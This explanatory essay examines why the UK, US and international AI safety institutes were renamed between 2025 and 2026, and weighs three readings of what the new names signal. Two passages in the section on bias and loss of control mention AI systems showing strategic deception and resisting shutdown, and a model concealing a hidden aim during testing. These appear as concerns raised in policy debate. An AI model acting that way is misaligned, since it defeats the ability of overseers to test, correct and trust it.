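# Why government AI safety bodies were renamed, and what the new names signal

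## The bodies, their names and when they changed

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for dangerous abilities and failures, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. During 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the international network that links such bodies all dropped "safety" from their names, replacing it with words such as "security", "standards", "measurement" and "evaluation". The American body changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. Officials gave a reason for each change, but observers disagree about whether those reasons explain the new names and about how much else changed.

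### Where the institutes came from

Governments began to found these bodies around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there on the risks of the most capable AI models. A handful of private companies built those models and did most of the testing. The week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had argued that governments could not rely on the companies to assess their own models. To find out for itself whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent, a ministry needed specialists to design the test, computing power to run it and access to the model, preferably before its public release. Few ministries had any of these, so governments founded the institutes to try to provide them.

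The UK placed its institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US placed its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to connect their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work that November. The UK government's December 2025 press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

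Most of these bodies can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces a law. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press compared the US centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The US centre prescribes no standards, and its testing still depends on voluntary agreements, as it did under President Joe Biden, when the leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it. Burke puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A body like this needs the goodwill of the companies it tests and the politicians who fund it, so its name may matter more than that of an agency with statutory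 powers.

### Safety, security, evaluation and measurement

Safety means protection from harm in general, including unintended harm from accidents and system failures, such as a car's brakes failing. Security means protection from deliberate harm by attackers, criminals or hostile states, so it would cover theft of the car. In politics, "security" also suggests national security, which is associated with armies and intelligence services.

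By these definitions, security is part of safety, since failed brake lines endanger a driver whether the cause is sabotage or rust. In AI, a fraudster who uses a model to write convincing emails creates a security problem, while a model that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine creates a safety problem that nobody intended. A model that pursues some aim of its own against the wishes of the people running it is harder to classify. This has always been a central safety worry, but it counts as a security problem only if one treats the model as the attacker, or loss of control over it as a threat to the nation. A body that replaces "safety" with "security" in its name therefore leaves unclear whether it still covers harms that no human intends.

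An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, much like a driving test, in which an examiner sets tasks and scores the learner against a list. Measurement science is the study of how to make such tests accurate, repeatable and comparable. If a kilogram on one shop's scale is 900 grams on another's, nobody can compare their prices. AI evaluations have a similar problem when a model scores well by cheating, because the score no longer measures the ability being tested.

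A name that mentions only methods, such as evaluation and measurement, doesn't show what a body is for, as "safety" or "security" would. People can use these methods for almost any purpose. For example, a regulator worried about accidents, an intelligence agency and a company's sales department could all use the same test of a model's hacking skill.

### The changes of name, 2023 to 2026

The British body had four names in under two years, and two of the three changes came before 2025. It started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" being the usual word for the most capable models of the day. Two months later, at the Bletchley summit, the government made it a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute. The institute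 changed its name again in February 2025, after about fifteen months with "safety" in the title. The investor Ian Hogarth, who had become chair of the taskforce in June 2023, was still chair at the time.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the fourth name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. That day's UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The abbreviation remained AISI. The UK government's register entry for the old body, *AI Safety Institute*, lists it as closed as of 14 February, gives a change of name as the reason and lists the AI Security Institute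 as its successor.

Less than four months later, on 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. His tone was sharper than Kyle's. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The new centre would still make sure that commercial systems remained secure. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety", but took Lutnick to mean that the department would not abandon safety concerns.

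The network followed in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which became the network's coordinator at the same time, published the change on 9 December and attributed it to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Some later accounts wrongly date the change to February 2026.

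The second American change came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the idea to a United Nations speech about a week earlier, in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

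In technical usage, superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The order applies the term to everything that US law already defines as AI, a definition broad enough to include software that recommends films. Lawyers at Wiley Rein concluded in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes federal terminology, but that federal law will cover the same technologies unless Congress amends the statutes. They also noted that NIST had begun to update its wording. By 12 October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

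| Date | Old name | New name | Who announced it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Frontier AI Taskforce | UK government | Focus on risks from the most advanced models |
| November 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | AI Safety Institute | Rishi Sunak, UK prime minister | A permanent body for safety research and testing |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Peter Kyle, UK technology secretary | Focus on risks with security implications |
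| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Howard Lutnick, US commerce secretary | Free innovators from limits, keep systems secure |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Network members, through the UK government | Evolving priorities and the pace of AI |
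| Autumn 2026 (in use by 12 October) | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Followed Donald Trump's order of 29 September | "Artificial" undersells the technology |

The reason in the last row concerns a whole technology, not just one small centre. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, described the new term's adoption across the federal government, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the State and Energy departments using the old and new terms side by side. So the 2026 name is poor evidence of what anyone in Washington thought about the centre's work. Still, replacing only the term would have given "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", whereas the actual name puts innovation before standards, and the letters "AI" in its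 abbreviation now stand for "Advancing Innovation".

### Name, mandate and work programme

A government body's name, mandate and work programme can each change without the others changing. The mandate is what the body's superiors formally tell or empower it to do. The work programme is what it does in practice, which shows in its teams, spending, tests, grants and publications. The US centre provides an example of each kind of change.

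Its name changed without its mandate in the autumn of 2026. Lutnick's statement of June 2025 had set out six tasks for CAISI, among them voluntary agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessments of rival countries' systems. The page NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026, has the same six tasks in the same order and almost the same words. "AI" has become "SI" throughout. Two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory have given way to vaguer ones to NIST staff, and that is nearly all. The new vocabulary has since spread to the centre's publications, such as a draft guide that NIST put out for comment until February 2027, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. (Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model.)

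The US AI Safety Institute's mandate had already changed once without a change of name. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing and gave it a list of new duties. Lutnick's department later dropped the name but kept the idea of a primary point of contact.

Burke reported that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre was still called CAISI then and still had its six tasks from 2025, but its declared priorities already differed from that list. In March, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for the centre, with spreading the adoption of AI through the US economy first and the secure deployment of American AI fourth.

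Control of a body can also shift without showing in its name or published tasks. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier, well before its second change of name.

Usually, however, several changes happen at once, which makes them harder to separate. Kyle said in February 2025 that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". The same press release announced the new name and a new criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Whether that limit cut any existing work depends on how much work on bias the institute had been doing, which can't be determined from the announcement of a name.

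The American change of June 2025 was just as open to interpretation. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing the day after Lutnick's announcement, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". The group and Carvao were interpreting the same statement before either could know what the centre would do.

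Disagreement over the renamings has produced three interpretations. The first is that the mission really changed, and governments gave up part of the work of guarding against AI's unintended harms in favour of national security and economic advantage. The second is that the new names were signals to sceptical governments, above all the Trump administration, and let the bodies continue much the same work in terms those governments would accept. The third is that the new names describe the work better, because the bodies had always spent most of their time on security risks and the science of testing.

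## The view that the new names marked a real change of mission

Along with its new name, the British institute gained a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the policy research group AI Now Institute, saw this as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence and national security. She warned that officials acting "under the banner of security" might give such systems only "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and clear them before they were ready. The models have cyber vulnerabilities, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data they were trained on. Khlaaf therefore wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

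Khlaaf welcomed the signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but feared it would do the security work badly. Khlaaf did not mention bias or discrimination.

Two months later Khlaaf and West (2025) made the argument at length in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants ask whether a particular system, in a particular use, stays below a level of risk that society has accepted. General tests of a model's abilities can't establish this, and Khlaaf and West counted the UK institute among the bodies relying on them. They predicted that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards would backfire because the two interact, as when an unreliable commercial model inside a military system gives attackers new ways in. Outsiders would then have little to check, because companies keep details of the model secret and the military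 classifies how it is used. They also accused AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of having replaced the engineering meaning of "safety" with a vaguer one before 2025, so by their account the institute had less of a safety mission to lose.

The American case rests more directly on the name. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that "language is never neutral" and that the new name "codifies governing intent". They saw a move from a vision of AI governance built on long-term risk and public accountability to one built on innovation, speed and competitiveness. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" to government for AI companies, which they read as a request for speed over scrutiny. They also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the administration's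 planned AI Action Plan. Close to 94% of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from Big Tech supported faster development with fewer restraints.

These figures are weaker evidence about the institute than they look. The commenters were responding to a national plan before Lutnick announced the new name, and even among Big Tech commenters, 41% is less than half. Carvão had been less critical a month earlier in *From Safety to Secure Innovation*, writing that the centre would keep some of the institute's core objectives and welcoming its commitment to standards. But Carvão worried that security covers technical and operational matters, while safety can also include a system's effects on people and institutions, which left open "whether security will be enough for a safe future". The announcement had not changed between the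 two articles, but the second drew partly on events outside the centre, such as a failed attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws.

Five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a plan that kept the word "safety". A source who had seen an early draft of the press release said the body would have largely the same responsibilities as before. The administration had evidently considered keeping "safety" in the name of much the same institute, so the name alone is weak evidence of intent. But somebody removed the word during those five days, and that change was probably deliberate.

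### From a word to a work programme

A new name can change a body's mission only if the name determines which harms the body considers, those harms determine whom it hires and consults, and those people determine what it does. Critics of the renamings seldom separate these steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that the scope of "AI safety" decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten research conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. That count is low partly because the classifier had to put each paper in a single category and the definitions placed discrimination under ethics. Still, the finding weakens the case of critics who blame the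 word "security" for the neglect of bias, because most safety researchers were already working on other topics before the institutes changed their names.

"Safety" also doesn't refer to the same harms everywhere. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near "safety" more often than chance would predict in official texts on AI. The most closely associated word was "health" in EU texts, "robustness" in American ones, and "stability" in Chinese ones, where the single word *anquan* means both safety and security. The new British name is just as open to interpretation. The OECD's policy database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), says the change reflects a *broader* mandate that covers both safety and security (though it dates the change a month too early). The government excluded bias from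 the British institute's remit in an explicit sentence, which would have had the same effect under the old name.

The link from the harms the institute focuses on to the people it works with looks stronger. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, lists the institute's partners as the defence laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the wider national security community. Kyle also stressed the institute's work with AI companies. The list includes no civil society groups. A body that works mainly with these partners will probably hear more about hostile states than about unfair benefit decisions. But Kyle, as minister, chose both the partners and the name, so both could have followed from a decision about priorities, and the name need not have caused anything.

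Even a change of advisers takes time to affect an institute's work, because researchers have projects under way and keep their tools and interests after a renaming. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which is otherwise critical of the British change, noted that Inspect, the institute's free testing software, survived it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was relaxed about the change when the UK announced it. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", he said, as quoted by MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. Carson was expressing a hope, and the institute's teams and spending are better evidence of whether it came true than the word "security" in the new name.

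### Securitisation theory

Political scientists of the Copenhagen School have a theory of what happens when governments call something a security matter, set out in Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argue that security is a status people confer on an issue. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks. Governments treat accidents as a fact of life, but have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

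The process, called securitisation, begins when someone with authority, usually a minister or a government, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as the state or the economy. This declaration is only a "securitising move" until an audience, which may be the public or a political elite, accepts it. If the audience does, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, special powers or force. The declaration is a speech act, meaning that the speaker does something by saying the words. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's examples of speech acts, which include betting, making a promise and naming a ship.

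If the theory applies to the institutes, the word "security" should give their work higher priority and probably more money. It should also lead officials to publish less and face fewer public challenges to their choices. They might gain new powers too, such as the power to demand access to a company's models. The theory would therefore explain how a name alone could matter, which the first interpretation otherwise leaves unexplained. It also matches Khlaaf and West's fear of secrecy.

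This account fits events only partly. Kyle presented AI as a matter of national security, but in his statement to Parliament he asked for no exceptional powers and promised to share the institute's research with allies. The complaint in Lutnick's announcement about regulation in the name of national security looks more like an attempt to take AI out of the realm of emergency, even though he kept national security standards for the centre's own tests. The timing is also a problem, because Guo and Zhang treat talk of existential and systemic risk from AI as the securitising move, and that talk flourished while the institutes still had "safety" in their names.

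Scholars have since focused less on single dramatic declarations. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, gives more weight to everyday practices and routines. On this view, a renaming matters less than which results officials classify and who attends the meetings. The review also notes that scholars haven't agreed on how to tell when an audience has accepted a securitising move, a problem that is hard to avoid here. A change of policy might be a sign, but policies change by degrees. So the theory is more useful for deciding what to look for in the institutes' records than for proving that the new names changed the institutes.

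### Bias and loss of control

Some people who say the institutes abandoned safety are referring to work on bias and other social harms, while others are referring to work on accidents and loss of human control over AI. The British government answered the two complaints differently.

Rost makes the first complaint about the UK, arguing that the change of name "removed civil society concerns from scope" and so gave affected people less chance to contest the institute's decisions. The paper scores six systems of AI governance on six criteria drawn from political theory, using a scale from "strong" to "failing". Rost rates the UK institute "strained" on whether affected people keep some control over decisions, partly because of the renaming and partly because companies can stop cooperating whenever they like. The institute's one "failing" mark is for being unable to force a company to change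 or withhold a model, which it also could not do under its old name. Rost acknowledges that the scores are a single analyst's judgements. Rost cites AI Now's statement to support the point about civil society, although Khlaaf had raised a different worry.

Kyle replied that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a grant programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. This answers the charge that the government had dropped the subject, but not the narrower charge that bias researchers had lost their place in the body with early access to the most powerful models. Kyle did not suggest that either programme would test models before release.

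On the day of the British announcement, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the institute's listed priorities left out accidents, since all of them had a clear perpetrator, such as a fraudster or a hacker. The group pointed out that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that one that malfunctioned while running a power grid or a water supply could do enormous damage without any attacker. It compared worrying only about misuse to checking the pilot and ignoring the aeroplane. The history of the field gives this objection some support. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recounts that early researchers were concerned with keeping powerful future systems controllable, and that an influential later paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", centred on accidents and treated protection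 from malicious actors as a separate, neighbouring field. A body that took its new name literally would work on protection from malicious actors and drop the problems that AI safety research began with.

Kyle did not take the new name literally. Ten days after announcing it, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be "critical to this mission". So the institute's stated scope still included loss of control, but no longer bias. The Center for AI Policy itself saw little reason to fight over the wording. It said American policymakers could copy the British name, provided that their own institute kept working on both misuse and technical failures.

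*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a more recent version of this complaint, focused on verification. It lists the British and American renamings alongside the changing titles of the international AI summits, and says that each had its own cause but that the common direction was "away from pre-deployment catastrophic-risk verification as the dominant public frame". Seth and Sankarapu worry that a model that conceals a hidden aim during a test may give the same answers as a model with no such aim, so testers would need evidence from inside the model. They concede that testing of outward behaviour has grown, and they count the UK institute among the bodies responsible. Their evidence of an institutional retreat consists largely of names and titles, which can support their claim about public framing but not the stronger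 claim that the institutes gave up the work.

The two complaints overlap. Silva and Oduro mention a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. The algorithm discriminated and also failed at its task, with no attacker involved. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* argues on philosophical grounds that AI safety should cover all efforts to prevent harm from AI, from bias to catastrophe, and that people should judge those efforts on their merits. On this view, a remit that drops bias but keeps loss of control is arbitrary.

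There is still a practical argument for the line. The Center for AI Policy observed that, for some people, "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. If ministers or members of Congress suspect a testing body of policing speech, they may cut its funding, and its work on biological weapons and loss of control would end too. Dropping bias from the remit could protect the rest. A narrow remit also suits a small body, since one with the American centre's budget can't test for everything. But people who suffer harms outside the remit lose out, and the trade is worthwhile only if the remit narrows no further. In Britain that depends heavily on ministers. As Rost points out, no legislation created the institute, so a later minister could remove loss of control from its remit as easily as Kyle kept it in.

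## The view that the new names were signals to sceptical governments

When Kyle renamed the British institute, he kept loss of control in its remit but replaced "safety", the word people usually use when discussing that risk, with "security". According to the signalling view, he chose "security" for people outside the institute, above all the Trump administration, and expected the researchers to carry on much as before. The institute had a practical reason to care what the administration thought, because it depended on voluntary access to unreleased models, mostly from American companies.

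### The Paris summit

The case for this view begins with Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three days before the British announcement. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told delegates that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Axios (2025) highlighted his line that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also wanted AI to stay free of ideological bias and censorship.

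The US and the UK then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical, safe and secure. Its 60 signatories included France, China and India. Vance went on to speak at the Munich Security Conference on the same day as Kyle.

Several observers connected these events. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described the UK as reshaping its policy to align better with the US. A London Business School commentary went further, concluding that the British government had "clearly listened to Vance" and presenting the new name as part of a quick response.

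The content of the announcement supports this view better than the dates do. Vance had complained about ideological bias and censorship, and the British press release ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Vance had also distinguished between stopping a predator from harming a child online, which he supported, and stopping adults from reading what a government considers misinformation. The UK government gave AI-made images of child sexual abuse as an example of what the institute's new criminal misuse team would study.

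But Vance's speech itself probably didn't cause the renaming, which came only three days later. The press release also announced a new team, a partnership with the defence laboratory and an agreement with the AI company Anthropic, all of which must have been in preparation before he spoke. Earlier that month, the government had announced its plan to outlaw AI tools for making abuse images. Ministers could still have been responding to the new administration, whose views were already public. In January, as Rost notes, an executive order had revoked the federal AI safety requirements that Biden introduced.

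The timing also doesn't show whether the new name was only a signal or part of a real change of policy, since a government that wanted to please Washington could have changed its institute's work or just the name. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treated the refusal to sign in Paris as the first sign of a new strategy, and the new name as a significant change in the institute's mission. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) likewise described a turn away from AI safety towards American priorities, after which both countries' institutes worked only on security risks.

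### Stated reasons and inferred motives

British officials denied that they had followed the US in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", a Downing Street spokesperson said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position, the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported. The government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address hard questions about national security.

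These denials are weak evidence, since a government that had followed Washington would probably have denied it too. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to see exactly what the government objected to in the declaration. But the government's explanation did not change. Twycross (2025), a minister whose brief was gambling and heritage, repeated it almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords.

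The Law Gazette observed that the two countries had apparently refused to sign the declaration for opposite reasons. Britain found the text too vague, especially on security, while the US gave no reasons but had made its dislike of regulation clear. If that is right, a simpler explanation for the week's events is that British ministers who cared strongly about national security would have disliked the declaration and liked the word "security", whatever Vance said.

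The Downing Street denial was about the declaration, though, not the institute's name. Kyle (2025) simply repeated the official reason for the name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. None of the coverage quotes an official, named or unnamed, saying that the government chose the word to please Washington.

There is better evidence that Britain wanted to please Washington in general. The BBC noted that Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium at the time, and that Britain did not plan to retaliate immediately. UKAI, a British trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal to sign partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The most direct testimony is about a different decision, the delay of a planned AI bill. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cited a Guardian report in which anonymous Labour sources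 said that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. If ministers would delay a law for that reason, they might well change a name for it too, but this is an inference.

The law firm Pinsent Masons came closest to stating the signalling view outright, although it was writing about the declaration. It suggested that the refusal to sign might be more about "rhetoric and signals to both the market and trade partners" than a major shift in policy. It noted that the government had just introduced a code of practice on AI cybersecurity and still promised binding rules for the most powerful systems. Twycross repeated the promise of legislation in July, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government would do anything to satisfy Vance. But the promise committed the government to little, and Rost found that no such bill had passed by early 2026.

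A small difference between two versions of Kyle's announcement also bears on its intended audience. The day before the speech, Bloomberg Law quoted Kyle from an advance press release as saying, "This is a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". The line is close to Vance's language in Paris, but it does not appear in the version the government published, in which Kyle promised to protect British citizens "and those of our allies". Ministers evidently expected foreigners to read the announcement, though that is normal for a speech in Munich.

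The renaming did not win over everyone who found "safety" too gloomy. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, wanted governments to concentrate on putting AI to use. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), its head of digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, said the UK government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" instead of "doubling down" on narrow risks. Bhatti judged the institute by what it would do, so the new name made little difference to her view.

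### The American version of the argument

The signalling view fits the American change of June 2025 less easily. Lutnick belonged to the sceptical government, so the new name can't have been a message to it from outside. People in the Commerce Department may have wanted to protect a useful body from colleagues who associated it with Biden. Or the administration may have wanted to show its supporters that Biden's institute was gone, while keeping most of it.

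The institute needed protection. Axios reported that it had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, and that the American government had left it out of the Paris summit. The early draft of the announcement, which kept "safety" in the name, also kept the institute's international work. Axios thought NIST's funding would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than the new name, and the administration was then proposing to cut NIST's budget.

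Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is the best-known source for the claim that the American body continued its core mission under a new name. Its president, Carson, attributed this to support from both parties, as MacKenzie reported, and pointed to the tasks Lutnick had listed, including evaluating models and looking for security vulnerabilities and risks in American and foreign systems.

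Carson's statement supports only the part of the signalling view that concerns the work. He did not say that the name was a disguise, or that anyone had chosen it to placate sceptics. ARI also had reason to sound pleased, because it wanted Congress to give the centre enough money and authority, and Carson asked for both in the same statement. It would have been unwise to call the new name a defeat while asking a Republican Congress for funding. Carson may have been sincere, but ARI would probably have issued a similar statement if he had been worried.

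### Costly signals, cheap talk and decoupling

Economists have studied when a signal is credible. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence imagined employers who can't tell which applicants are productive. Suppose weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and better workers are worth 2, and education makes nobody more productive. Employers pay 2 to people with a diploma and 1 to everyone else. If the effort of earning a diploma costs a weaker worker the equivalent of 1.5 and a better worker 0.75, only the better workers will get one, because the extra pay is 1. The diploma is a costly signal, and it works because it costs weaker workers more. If it cost everyone the same, it wouldn't help employers tell them apart.

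A new name requires a new logo, signs and web address, which cost a ministry about the same whether or not it plans to change the work. Dropping the word "safety" may do slightly more political damage to a government that still wants to lead the world on AI safety than to one that has lost interest, so the change is at least a little informative. Britain's refusal to sign in Paris probably did it more damage. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that the refusal could undercut the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI.

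A message can still be informative when the sender gives up nothing by sending it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the classic analysis of cheap talk. In their main example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is less than a quarter, the sender can truthfully convey at least a rough idea of the number, such as whether it is high or low. Otherwise, the receiver should ignore everything the sender says. The value of cheap talk therefore depends on how far the two sides want the same thing.

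Britain and the Trump administration both wanted to know whether foreign models could help hackers, so an announcement that the institute would work on cyber-attacks was believable. The two governments disagreed about regulation, so American officials had less reason to believe any hint that Britain had given up on regulating.

The new name probably didn't deceive anyone, since Kyle said publicly that the institute's work would not change. But it could still be useful. An official in Washington who wants to keep working with the British may find it easier to defend a joint project with a "security" institute to a superior who has just heard Vance dismiss safety.

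The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan made the related argument in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the structures and vocabulary that people around them consider proper because this brings them legitimacy and money, whether or not it helps their work. When those expectations conflict with the work, organisations loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school might adopt a fashionable curriculum on paper while its teachers go on teaching as before.

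They expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, because an inspector would notice the gap. This makes the British institute an unusual candidate, since it publishes many of its test results and some of its software. Decoupling may also be temporary. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that the staff had observed mostly on paper, which caused turmoil. A minister could likewise begin to enforce a focus on "security" years after someone chose the word for show.

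### How much a new name should change one's mind

An example with invented numbers shows why a signal that is easy to send can be weak evidence. Suppose that 100 of 200 institutes have shifted their work away from safety. Governments rename 90 of these, and they also rename 60 of the 100 that haven't shifted, perhaps to please an ally. So 90 of the 150 renamed institutes have shifted. An observer who first put the chance of a shift at 50% should raise it to only 60% after seeing a new name.

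Now suppose the observer sees the institute move much of its budget from research on accidents to research on crime. Perhaps 80% of institutes whose work has shifted would do this, and 10% of the others, for example because of a change in accounting. With 100 institutes of each kind, 90 would move their budgets this way, and 80 of those would have shifted their work. The observer should therefore be 89% sure that this institute's work has shifted.

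The observer can also learn from a budget that stays the same. If the name and the budget are otherwise unrelated, 18 of the 90 renamed institutes whose work has shifted would keep the same budget, as would 54 of the 60 whose work hasn't. Of these 72 institutes with unchanged budgets, only a quarter have shifted their work. An observer who sees a new name and an unchanged budget should therefore be less worried than at the start.

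This result depends heavily on the 60% figure. If no powerful ally disliked the word "safety", governments might rename only 10% of the institutes whose work hadn't shifted, and a new name would then raise the observer's belief to 90%. The new name is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the work when Washington pushes harder for it. This partly undermines the argument of critics who cite both Vance's speech and the new name as evidence that Britain abandoned safety, since the speech may itself have pushed Britain to change the name.

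### Companies and funds that changed their names

Research on companies shows that audiences can respond strongly to a name alone. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-related names, such as ones ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained an average of about 74% beyond what would otherwise have been expected. The gains were similar for companies that did hardly any business on the internet, and they did not disappear in the following months.

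After the crash of 2000, companies began dropping ".com" from their names. Cooper, Rau and three colleagues reported in *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* (2005) that shares in these companies gained about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement. This is a closer parallel to dropping "safety" in 2025 than adding ".com" is, because these companies were removing a word that had gone out of favour.

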